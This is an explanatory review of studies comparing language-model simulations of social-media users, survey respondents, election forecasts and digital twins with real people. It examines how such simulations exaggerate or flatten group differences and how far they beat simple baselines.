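For vocabulary, the researchers used a version of the type-token ratio, which compares the number of different words in a text with the total number of words. The plain ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words keep coming back, so they took logarithms:

diversity = log(different words + 1) / log(total words + 1).

The models' vocabulary was more varied than people's over a handful of replies, but less varied over thousands. The models keep reusing the same stock of words, which a reader who checks only a few examples won't notice.

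DeepSeek V3's vocabulary was closer in diversity to that of real pro-Republican replies when the model had past posts than when it had only the political leaning. With the most common function words removed, the real replies contained 4,434 different words out of 11,550, a diversity score of 0.90. DeepSeek V3's replies contained 2,793 out of 12,748 (0.84) with only the leaning and 3,671 out of 11,782 (0.88) with past posts.

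Partisan symbols showed the largest exaggerations. In DeepSeek V3's replies with past posts, the rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often as in real replies, and hashtags such as #MAGA and #kamalaharris2024 appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often. A few hostile hashtags, including #oldmantrump, were slightly less common than in real replies. The ratios for individual hashtags are unreliable because the real users wrote only 97 hashtags in all, and a ratio based on one or two human uses could easily have been half or twice as large. But the overall excess is clear, since real users wrote about one hashtag for every 40 replies and DeepSeek V3 wrote more than one for every two.

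### Does more context make exaggeration worse?

Nudo and colleagues' central finding is that giving the models a fuller picture of a user made them more consistent with that user and also more exaggerated. They reach the same conclusion in the version published in *Online Social Networks and Media* in January 2026.

The emoji counts fit the finding well. When given only a user's leaning, four of the six models used fewer emojis than the real users did. When also given past posts, all six used at least twice as many. Hashtags don't fit, although the paper treats them together with emojis. Every model overused hashtags in both conditions. Adding past posts sharply increased the number of hashtags for the larger Mistral model, changed it little for three others and reduced it for both Google models, including a drop from 905 to 279 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash also wrote more neutral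 replies with past posts than without them, though it was one of the two models whose replies were more toxic than real users' replies. No model exaggerated every trait, and context didn't push every trait in the same direction. The finding holds for toxicity, for emojis and, in five of the six models, for partisanship.

The two conditions also differ in their instructions, not just in the amount of context. The first prompt gave the user's ideology only as a number. DeepSeek's small model sometimes responded by discussing the prompt itself, including the user's score of −0.64. A user who scored 0.3 counted as Republican in the analysis, but the prompt described values near 0 as neutral, so a model that wrote mild replies for this user was arguably following instructions. The second prompt told the model that the bio reflected the user's ideology and values and should guide its tone. Shin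 and colleagues suggest that models treat each detail in a prompt as something to display. If so, this instruction alone would make the replies more partisan. A third condition, with the 30 posts but no mention of ideology, would have helped separate the effect of the posts from that of the instruction.

The study covers single replies, and every post in it is about the election. Someone who writes mostly about football would therefore appear to write only about politics, and the researchers accept that a broader sample of each user's posts might have changed the results. This limits how far the findings extend beyond politics, but it doesn't explain the gap within politics, since real users replying to the same election posts stayed neutral about half the time. The 100-character limit may matter too, because more than a quarter of the real replies were longer than that, and a slogan fits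 in a short reply more easily than an argument does. But the limit applied in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference between them.

All the labels come from automated classifiers, which can misread sarcasm and may be politically biased. This is a particular problem for the claim that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. Nudo and colleagues call this tendency consistent, but their hashtag comparison shows only a slight excess on the Republican side. The reply counts suggest the opposite, since all six models, when given users' past posts, wrote at least twice as many pro-Democratic replies as the real users did and fewer pro-Republican ones. These totals don't show which users the models were simulating in the extra replies, so they can't prove the opposite claim, but they make the original claim hard to accept without better evidence.

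The researchers attribute the exaggeration to training, which they say gives extra weight to slogans and labels because these predict the surrounding text so well, but they ran no experiment on training to test this. They also suggest that the prompt's design isn't responsible, although they tried only two prompts and got very different results from them.

### Studies that found the opposite

Several later comparisons found simulated posts milder than real ones. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, and trained a classifier to tell the imitations from human replies. When the models worked from a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. Toxicity was among the most useful clues on all three platforms,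 and the models' replies consistently scored lower for toxicity than people's, according to press coverage that the blogger Stephen Downes quotes.

This conflicts less with Nudo and colleagues' results than it seems to. The description was a summary GPT-4o had written from the user's replies, so the models were given none of the user's own words. Nudo and colleagues' models were also mild when they were given no past posts.

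Pagan and colleagues then added information step by step. The written description made the replies no harder to detect than a prompt with no information about the user. Ten examples of the user's past replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, and retrieving relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Even then, toxicity remained an important clue, and on X and Reddit it became more important relative to other clues. The simulated replies could have been too toxic or not toxic enough, since a classifier can use either difference.

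The imitations that were harder to detect were also less similar in meaning to the person's real replies. Typical similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky. When each model wrote 20 candidate replies, the one most likely to pass as human was rarely the one closest in meaning to the real reply. The two coincided only slightly more often than they would by chance.

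Buitrago López, Ortega Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Realism of LLM-powered Social Agents*, found a much larger gap, with simulated replies milder than real ones. They compared 58,555 real reactions to Spanish news items with the same number from each of five open-weight models writing as invented users. Human annotators had labeled 4.03% of the real reactions as hateful. An automated detector flagged six replies from Mistral 24B, one each from Llama 8B and Qwen3, and none from the other two models. Refusals are unlikely to be the main reason, because the researchers switched to model versions that refuse less where necessary.

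Models given the same news and the same prompt differed widely in emotional tone. Of the real users' reactions, 63% were negative and 9% were positive. Mistral 24B's replies were 71% negative, while GPT-OSS's were 93% positive. The prompt may have encouraged GPT-OSS's positive replies, because it told the models they could express emotions "such as enthusiasm, curiosity, doubt, or surprise", a list that omits anger.

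The researchers then trained the models further (fine-tuned them) on real Spanish posts and replies. Mistral 7B's share of hateful replies rose from zero to 5.5%, above the human rate, and Qwen3's rose to 2.6%. The other three models stayed near zero. The training data deliberately included many hateful examples, which may be why Mistral 7B exceeded the human rate. The percentages are rough because, on human text, the detector missed over half of the hateful replies, and about 40% of the replies it flagged were not hateful. The near-zero figures are more reliable, since even doubling six hateful replies in 58,555 would leave the rate near zero.

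*Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, by Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), is a closer parallel to the 2025 study because the model saw real past behavior. They gave Qwen3 8B three posts that a user had answered, along with the user's replies, and asked it to answer a fourth. Its replies in English and German showed more positive emotion than the real ones, so a few examples of someone's writing don't always lead a model to express that person's anger. Nudo and colleagues used a different model, number of examples and prompt, any of which could explain the different result. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Qwen3 8B came closer to the human replies on every measure of language the researchers used.

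Synthetic conversations can be more or less toxic than real ones, depending on the model. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) compares real cyberbullying conversations with synthetic ones. On average, GPT's conversations were less toxic than the real ones, and Grok's were more toxic by a similar amount. LLaMA's were closest to the real conversations in overall toxicity, but it distributed the toxicity among the participants' roles less accurately than GPT, which best preserved the order of the roles from least to most toxic. A developer who chose LLaMA for its average toxicity could therefore end up testing moderation rules on conversations in which the wrong participants are hostile.

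Simulated discussions can also be too agreeable without being too polite. *ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated Reddit threads with 9,817 real ones. In one example, users discuss a streaming service that keeps asking them to sign in. The real users offer workarounds and argue about them, and one tells the others to buy their own subscriptions. The simulated users repeat, in nearly the same words, that the app is "being weird again". Their comments are all of similar length, and none responds to another.

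Yu and colleagues compared simulated threads with real ones on 12 measures, including repetition, disagreement, politeness and the depth of replies. A simulation passed a measure if two statistical tests found no significant difference. Two existing simulation methods passed at most 17% of the time, while random samples of real threads passed 94% of the time when compared with each other. The researchers' own method passed 58% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the topic. It has an advantage over most simulations because it first reads a complete real thread, then copies its reply structure and comment lengths. Its results are therefore stronger evidence that models can write realistic threads from a good plan than that they can predict how a new discussion would go.

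None of these later studies reran Nudo and colleagues' two conditions with the same measures on a newer model. Most used small open-weight models, many with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the strongest current systems. Greater size alone may not make simulated replies more realistic. Pagan and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama was no harder to detect than the 8-billion-parameter one, and that models that had not been trained to follow instructions were harder to detect than those that had.

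## Simulated respondents compared with population surveys

Surveys are a more reliable standard for judging a simulation than replies on X, because all respondents answer the same questions and choose from the same options. Large surveys also reach enough people to show how opinions differ between and within groups.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 answer as respondents to the same election survey that Argyle and colleagues had used to compare GPT-3's votes with those of American voters. ChatGPT rated how warmly it felt toward various social and political groups. On average, its ratings looked much like the human ones, but they varied less, and the same prompt gave different results over three months. The researchers also ran regressions, which estimate how strongly each trait, such as age or party, is related to an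 answer when the other traits stay the same. According to *AI-generated survey data*, a set of research notes, 48% of these estimates were wrong, and about a third of the wrong ones showed a relationship in the opposite direction. A researcher using these answers to study why people dislike a group could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion, even though the averages were believable.

### Predicting individual answers

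*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four newer models on two surveys, using the same procedure for each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama (8 billion and 70 billion parameters). Ten questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and covered subjects such as the death penalty, trust in other people and confidence in banks. Another 16 came from the World Values Survey, with respondents from 63 countries, and covered subjects such as religion, corruption and immigration.

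For each question, the researchers sampled about 100 real respondents and gave the model each person's profile. The American profiles listed age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The international ones listed age group, sex, education, country and whether the person lived in a town or the countryside. The researchers used one prompt to have the model predict the person's answer and another to have it estimate the probability that the person would choose each option. They ran both prompts twice.

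A score such as 59% correct means little by itself, because some questions are much easier to guess than others. So Chen and colleagues compared the models with four simple baselines that use no language model. One always predicts the most common answer to the question. The main baseline is a lookup table that predicts the most common answer among people with the same demographics, or among a broader group if too few people match. The other two, logistic regression and a random forest, are standard statistical methods that use the same traits. They fitted all four baselines to half of the survey's respondents and tested them on the other half.

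On the American questions, the lookup table was right 58.9% of the time and logistic regression 62.2%. Sonnet 4.6 tied with the lookup table when it gave probabilities and scored 56.3% when it gave a single answer. The smaller Llama scored 49.6% with single answers. The models fell much further behind the table on the World Values Survey, where the table was right 38.8% of the time and the best model result was 27.7%. Haiku's single answers were right 17% of the time.

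Accuracy overstates how far Sonnet fell behind the lookup table on the international questions. Most of them use a scale from 1 to 10, and a prediction of 2 for someone who answered 1 is counted as wrong. Sonnet's accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than the table's, but its answers were off by 1.84 points on average, compared with 1.74 for the table.

The lookup table also has an advantage that a company testing a new product wouldn't have, because it was built from thousands of real answers to the same question. Anyone who already has those answers has little need for a simulation, and a new question has no such table. A model that ties with the table on American attitudes has therefore done fairly well. But the comparison does rule out a common reason for using simulated individuals, the belief that a model playing a 45-year-old conservative from Ohio can predict more about him than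 his demographics already imply.

Some predictions also depended on the order of the answer options, which should not matter. Reversing the options changed about 10% of Sonnet's and Haiku's predictions on the American questions. Running an identical prompt a second time changed only 1% to 3%. On the international questions, reversing the options changed 14% of Sonnet's predictions and 23% of Haiku's.

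### How much group membership explains

Chen and colleagues' stereotyping index measures whether a model treats a trait as more decisive than it is. It starts with η² ("eta squared"), the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups).

If η² is 0, all the groups have the same average answer. If it is 1, everyone in a group gives the same answer, and knowing the group is enough to predict it. The index subtracts the human value from the model's:

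stereotyping index = η² (model) − η² (humans).

A positive index means the simulation exaggerates how much of the variation the trait explains. In the invented two-group example, group membership explained 4% of the variation among real people and 81% in the simulation, so the index would be 0.77.

Calculating η² requires turning answers into numbers, which makes sense for a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" but not for unordered options. Chen and colleagues therefore also used Cramér's V, which needs only a table that counts how many members of each group chose each option. The calculation compares these counts with the ones that would appear if group and answer were unrelated, and adds up the differences in a statistic called χ² ("chi squared"). Then

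V = √( χ² / (n × (k − 1)) ),

where n is the number of people and k is the number of groups or the number of options, whichever is smaller. V also runs from 0 to 1. In the two-group example it is 0.2 for the real people and 0.9 for the simulation.

Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' answers on whether it is better for the man to work and the woman to look after the home. They explain 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation and up to 67% of the simulated variation. Among real respondents, the share with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. A model may have learned a pattern in which conservatives trust business and liberals don't, then applied it to nearly everyone.

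These are extreme cases. With single answers, the models' median indices ranged from 0.03 to 0.08 on the American survey and from 0.03 to 0.14 on the international one. The American figures also come from only three questions, including the ones about gender roles and banks, because the other seven have unordered options. Cramér's V, which covers all ten, was also usually higher for the models. For Sonnet's single answers, the median excess was 0.15 on the American survey and 0.16 on the international one. On the American survey, though, the difference was statistically clear for only 22 of 40 combinations of question and trait.

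Small samples probably inflate the lower scores. When a group has few members, its average can differ from the others by chance, and η² includes this difference in the variation that the group explains. With 100 people in seven political categories, chance alone would produce an η² of about 0.06 (6/99). Chen and colleagues calculated the human values from the full surveys, where chance hardly matters, and the models' values from about 100 respondents per question. A median excess of 0.05 is therefore weak evidence of stereotyping, although chance can't explain a rise from 1.5% to 67%.

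The larger Llama had a higher index than the smaller one on both surveys, and Sonnet usually had a higher index than Haiku. Chen and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not fix the problem. That holds for these four models, but none is a current frontier model, and two pairs are too few to establish a trend. The smallest model may also have had a low index because the profile affected its answers less, which would be consistent with its poor accuracy.

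### Choosing which group to target

Exaggerated differences between groups matter most when someone acts on them. For example, a marketing team might ask a simulation which age group cares most about a subject and aim its advertising at that group. To test this kind of decision, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale. They compared the gap between the highest and lowest groups in the simulation with the gap among real people.

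In Sonnet's single answers, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one. Most of the other models' medians were between two and four times the real gap. Sonnet picked the wrong top group in 50% of the American cases and 72% of the international ones. In 28% of the international cases, it showed a gap of at least 25 percentage points where the real gap was 10 points or less. For Haiku and the larger Llama, that figure reached 41%.

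One false split was over whether the government or individuals should be responsible for making sure people are provided for. Real answers differed by less than 5 points across education levels, while Sonnet's differed by 74 points. A political campaign that relied on the simulation might have written separate messages for graduates and non-graduates, even though their views were nearly the same.

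The small samples also affect these figures. With 100 respondents spread evenly over seven categories, each category has about 14 people, and one unusual answer moves its share by 7 points. The gap between the highest and lowest categories will tend to be too wide, even for a simulation without any bias. Calculating the human gaps from the same 100 people would have made the comparison fairer. The percentage of wrong choices also doesn't show how much they matter. If a bank looked for the political group with the most confidence in banks and picked the worst one, it would reach an audience in which 13% have a great deal of confidence instead of 24%. When the real groups are almost identical, choosing the wrong one hardly matters, and the more serious mistake is to believe that they differ meaningfully.

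### The Pew Research Center's test

The Pew Research Center found similar exaggeration of group differences when it compared synthetic surveys with high-quality polls. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, built their synthetic respondents as digital twins by putting profile information in the prompt. The twins estimated the public mood poorly, and the results varied with the AI model used.

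The near-universal answers that Smith and colleagues reported are particularly misleading because they hide a minority. If 70% of people support a policy and a synthetic survey shows 98%, a reader gets the right majority but would not know to ask why almost a third of the public disagrees.

The twins were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. Other research gives some support to the finding about Republicans. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's estimates of a group's average opinion were least accurate for conservative groups. In May 2026, the Pew Research Center also listed difficulty with Republican viewpoints among the common findings of research on AI polling, alongside stereotyping and understated disagreement.

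The pattern isn't universal. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, tested a system of digital twins called THESEUS and reported that it was off by 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 points for Republicans (*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, 2026).

There is less evidence on Black respondents. Futurism reported that in Verasight's first test, GPT-4o-mini overstated Black respondents' disapproval of Donald Trump by 15 percentage points. Gong and colleagues found roughly equal accuracy for white and non-white people, but they did not divide the non-white group further. Such a broad category could hide errors that offset each other, such as overstating a view among Black adults and understating it among Asian or Hispanic adults.

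Overall averages can hide errors in the same way. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* sums up the company's first test, in which the simulation came within four percentage points of the human result on familiar political questions. For subgroups, the average error was 10 points, and it reached 30 points for the smallest ones.

Pew and Verasight both have a stake in surveys of real people. *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026), published two days before Pew's test, describes the Center's policy of not using AI to create or model public opinion. Pew's and Verasight's results still deserve weight because Chen and colleagues, who are university researchers, found the same exaggeration in different surveys.

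### How the question can reverse the error

Some simulations make groups look too similar, probably in large part because of how the question is asked. Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B support a policy, and a model has both figures. If a researcher asks the model to predict one person's answer, its best guess is "yes" for any member of group A, which will be right 70% of the time, and "no" for any member of group B. After a thousand such questions, the two groups appear to disagree completely. If the researcher asks for percentages instead, a model that avoids extreme estimates may give figures too close to 50%.

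| | Support in group A | Support in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Model predicts each person's likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Model estimates percentages and hedges halfway toward 50% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

A model can exaggerate in the way shown in the second row without being prejudiced. The lookup table that outperformed the models in Chen and colleagues' study would do the same if its predictions were used as a silicon sample, because it gives everyone with the same profile the same answer. The study's prompt asked the model to "predict how this specific person would answer", which rewards choosing the most likely answer.

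Gong and colleagues directly compared the two ways of asking. They took 84 political questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, and divided people into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race, which gave 1,680 combinations of group and question. In one version, GPT-4o-mini explained its reasoning and then answered as a single member of the group, and the researchers repeated each request 20 times. In the other, the model estimated the percentage of the group that would choose each option.

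When GPT-4o-mini played individual group members, its answers varied far too little. The standard deviation was 0.423 lower than among real people, mostly because the model often gave the same answer all 20 times. A model that answered "yes" with a probability of 70% would give 20 identical answers less than once in a thousand attempts. When GPT-4o-mini estimated percentages instead, the standard deviation was 0.042 too high, so the simulated groups were slightly more divided than the real ones.

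The model therefore understated how much people with the same ideology agree. This error was largest for liberals and smallest for people who called themselves very conservative, but it was much smaller than the error from asking for 20 individual answers. Asking for percentages gave a more accurate average in 73% of the 1,680 cases and a closer match to the full set of answers in 77%. The exceptions included groups that were almost unanimous, for which 20 identical answers were more accurate than a cautious estimate.

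Errors in the estimated percentages were also easier to predict. A statistical model given only the question's wording, the group and the prompt explained 69% of the variation in these errors on questions it had not seen. For simulated individuals, the same approach did worse than assuming the average error every time. A pollster could use such predictions to decide which questions to put to real people.

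The study used one small model, and its training data may have included summaries of the 2022 survey, which came out several months before the training cutoff. Asking for percentages instead of simulating individuals also means that researchers can't see which people hold both of two opinions or ask a respondent follow-up questions.

Chen and colleagues found that asking for probabilities doesn't always remove the exaggeration. The table below includes their Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the simulated answers of the whole population were from the real ones. It is 0 when two sets of percentages are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The index columns give the median stereotyping index.

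| Model and prompt | Distance, US | Index, US | Distance, world | Index, world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, single answer | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.382 | 0.087 |
| Haiku 4.5, probabilities | 0.011 | 0.059 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| Sonnet 4.6, single answer | 0.082 | 0.081 | 0.274 | 0.107 |
| Sonnet 4.6, probabilities | 0.017 | 0.104 | 0.037 | 0.103 |
| Llama 70B, single answer | 0.072 | 0.051 | 0.293 | 0.136 |
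| Llama 70B, probabilities | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.046 | 0.054 |

Asking for probabilities brought every model much closer to the population's overall answers. It also lowered the larger Llama's stereotyping index on both surveys, but Sonnet's index stayed about the same on the international survey and rose on the American one. A company that checked only the overall percentages would see a large improvement from Sonnet and miss that the groups were as far apart as before. The comparison is rough because some rows cover fewer combinations of question and group, and 40% of Haiku's probability answers on the international survey were unusable.

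The exaggeration seems to have two sources. Asking for one answer per person produces some of it, and better questions can remove that part. But a model can also overestimate how much groups differ, and it will then report the wrong percentages however a researcher asks. Gong and colleagues measured the variation within groups but not how much of the total variation the groups explained, so their result doesn't show whether GPT-4o-mini has the same problem as Sonnet.

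Verasight's test of THESEUS also found that simulated groups were too similar. The system pulled every group toward an even split. It was off by 6.6 points for the population as a whole and by more for Democrats and Republicans, because the errors for the two parties ran in opposite directions and largely canceled in the total. It was within about 2 points on Trump's approval and on which party people would vote for in Congress, which pollsters ask about constantly, but off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the error from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample reduces random noise but not the model's systematic errors.

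### Forecasts of the 2026 midterm elections

Models' training data may include the results of past surveys and elections, so a good match can reflect memorization. Forecasting an election that hasn't happened yet avoids this problem. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, G. Elliott Morris and two colleagues made synthetic forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races and froze them five weeks before election day.

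They began with a table that divided the American population into 21 million cells, one for each combination of characteristics. They adjusted it to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. They then drew 1,000 personas for each state from the table and used GPT-6-sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, to estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate.

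The researchers compared the forecast margin between the two parties with the margin in polling averages from the same date. Their main measure was the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses more weight.

| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
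| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Much of the synthetic forecasts' disadvantage comes from their stronger Republican lean. The square of the total error equals the square of the average lean plus the square of the error that varies from race to race. Subtracting the lean therefore leaves an error of √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6 points, for the synthetic forecasts and √(6.4² − 3.8²), or about 5 points, for the polls. These are fairly close, and 14 races are too few to say much about a one-point difference. The forecasters couldn't have removed the lean in advance, because they didn't know how large it would be.

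The personas' largest errors were for young voters, independents who leaned toward neither party and people who had not voted in 2024. Past behavior is a weak predictor of how these groups will vote. Since the population table matched the 2024 result, the simulation may have stayed too close to that result while real voters moved toward the Democrats. The polls had a milder version of the same problem. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that the polls got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage.

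Verasight's simulation of voters with GPT-6-sol usually got the direction of demographic differences right when compared with a large voter poll for CNN, with a correlation of 0.79. It made the differences too small, so it did not caricature the voters. Chen and colleagues found the opposite with single answers. The form of the question may explain this, since Verasight collected a probability for each persona, and cautious probabilities make groups look alike. The two studies also used different models and subjects, so this explanation is a guess.

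Verasight has a commercial interest in showing that synthetic polls can't replace human ones. It also built the synthetic system it tested, and a company that sells simulations might have built a better one. But it finalized its forecasts before the election, and anyone can check the results. The published errors use preliminary returns from November 5, so later counts could change them slightly. A forecast based on the same population table without a language model would be a useful comparison, because the 2024 results in the table may account for much of the system's performance.

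An academic forecast for the same election erred in the opposite direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated voters in the House of Representatives elections. They gave their personas invented biographies and memories of major events, showed some of them news, and led them through the mental steps that survey researchers believe people take when answering a question. The simulation put the Democrats ahead by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Because the polls generally understated the Democrats' advantage, the estimate was probably off by somewhat less than 10 points, but still far too high.

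Personas with only demographic traits were less favorable to the Democrats than the polls were. Adding biographies, memories and news moved the estimate toward the polls, then well past them. Personas that used news to form their judgments also favored the Democrats more than those that saw none, although the uncertainty was large. Jonaitis and colleagues describe a persistent leftward bias, but Verasight's forecasts leaned right in the same election year. A pollster therefore can't correct silicon samples by shifting them all a few points toward one party.

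## Digital twins compared with the people they copy

Researchers can test digital twins more strictly than synthetic polls by comparing each twin's answers with those of the person it copies.

Park, Zou and colleagues built the best-known twins in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. It followed a script that sociologists had written for an earlier project and added its own follow-up questions. The script covers the person's life story and subjects such as race and policing. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To get an answer from a twin, the researchers put the person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

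The participants also answered 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

### What "85% accurate" means

On the survey questions, participants gave the same answer in both rounds 81.25% of the time. This is their test-retest reliability, and it makes a sensible yardstick because some answers change from one week to the next for reasons no twin could know. The twins matched the first-round answers 68.85% of the time. The study's best-known figure divides one by the other:

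normalized accuracy = 68.85% / 81.25% ≈ 85%.

So the twins did not get 85% of the answers right. They got almost a third of them wrong.

A twin's accuracy can also exceed the person's own consistency. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time. Two of her answers will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a twin that always answers "yes" will match her 80% of the time, for a normalized accuracy of 118% (0.80 / 0.68).

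The bigger difficulty is at the bottom of the scale, because a method that uses no information about the individual still scores well above zero. Park and colleagues revised the study in 2026 as *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which shows how much this matters. They used the same participants' data but ran the twins on Claude Opus 5.5, built some twins from survey answers as well as interviews, and dropped 27 questions that overlapped too closely with the interview. The last column of the table below sets the most common answer at 0% and people's own consistency at 100%.

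| Source of the predicted answer | Exact matches | Divided by people's own consistency | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone already gives a normalized accuracy of 75%. The interview raises a twin's accuracy halfway from that baseline to the person's own consistency, a real gain but smaller than "87%" suggests. Demographics add almost nothing. The newer model doesn't seem to have helped the interview twins much, since GPT-4o had reached 68.85% in the original study, though on a slightly different set of questions.

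### Twins that anyone can rebuild

Park and colleagues have not released their interviews publicly, to protect the participants' privacy. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a public dataset that other researchers can use to build and test twins. It contains the answers 2,058 Americans gave over four rounds in early 2025. The first three rounds covered 500 questions. The fourth repeated 88 of these, which came from 16 classic experiments on biased judgment and a study of product prices. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini each person's answers to the other questions and had it predict their answers to these 88.

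Their measure of accuracy gives partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − real answer| / range of the scale.

On a yes-or-no question, a prediction scores either 1 or 0. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 5 for someone who answered 7 scores 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. These scores therefore aren't comparable with the exact matches in the interview study.

The twins averaged 71.7% accuracy and the participants' own retest averaged 81.7%, which gives a normalized accuracy of about 88%. But random answers scored 59.2%, or 72% of the retest figure. Partial credit raises the scores of guesses, especially when the real answers are near the middle of the scale and no guess can be very far off.

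### The Columbia mega-study

The 88 questions came mostly from published experiments, which a language model may have read about in training. Peng and colleagues, a largely Columbia-based team that overlaps with the dataset's creators, ran 19 further studies, many of them new, on the same panel between April and June 2025. They covered topics such as sharing news, online privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. The researchers preregistered all 19 studies, recording their plans before they collected the data. In total, 1,784 people took part, and GPT-4.1, acting as each participant's twin, answered the same questions. The paper first came out in 2025 as *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* and has since appeared in *Science Advances* under the "funhouse mirrors" title.

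Across 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a particular article, the full twins had an average accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. GPT-4.1 scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts. The difference between the demographic version and the full twins was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). Most of the improvement over random answers therefore came from the model's general predictions of how people answer, and adding about 500 personal answers to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.014. The participants' retest accuracy of 0.817 is a rough comparison because it comes from the repeated Twin-2K-500 questions, not these studies.

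The twins do somewhat better when judged by correlation, which measures, for each outcome, whether people with higher answers also had twins with higher answers. A correlation of 1 means the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in line with the people's, and 0 means there is no such relationship. The average was 0.197 for the full twins and 0.145 for the demographic version. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins carried some information about individuals, but not much.

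Digital twins can be highly accurate even when they don't capture how individuals differ. In an invented example, four people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and two systems make twins of them.

| | Real answer | Twins that all give the average | Twins that are always 2 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Person 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Person 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
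| Accuracy | | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | | 0 | 1 |

The twins that all answer 4 are off by half a point on average, so their accuracy is 1 − 0.5/6, or 0.92. But their answers never vary, so they don't show how the four people differ. Their correlation with the real answers is therefore undefined, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0. The other twins rank the four people perfectly but get every answer wrong. They would be more useful to a charity deciding which supporters to call first, but the twins that all answer 4 would give it a better estimate of how much support it has.

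For one of the real outcomes, a rating of how little control people felt they had, using the full profile instead of demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

The twins weren't especially good at estimating population averages either. Their average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which is about as far off as the average of ten randomly chosen people would be. The personal information didn't reduce this error.

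### Five distortions

The latest version of the paper sorts the twins' failures into five distortions. One of these, "insufficient individuation", means the twins are too much like one another. Their answers varied less than the participants' for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and statistically significantly less for 146. The full profiles added variation, but Peng and colleagues think it was too little to offset the uniformity of the underlying model.

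A digital twin stereotypes when its answers shift toward the person's demographic type. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, the news release for the journal version, gives the example of a twin that answers as an average woman instead of the particular woman it copies. Park and colleagues tested for this problem in their own data by checking whether a twin agreed more with its person or with a simulation given only the person's demographics. Twins made from a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves agreed more with the demographic simulation, by 15.6 percentage points.

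The twins also had "ideological biases", which Peng and colleagues describe as both pro-human and pro-technology. The twins were more likely than the participants to believe that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. They were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising. In one study, people rated ideas lower when told that digital twins had come up with them, while the twins rated ideas lower when told that people had.

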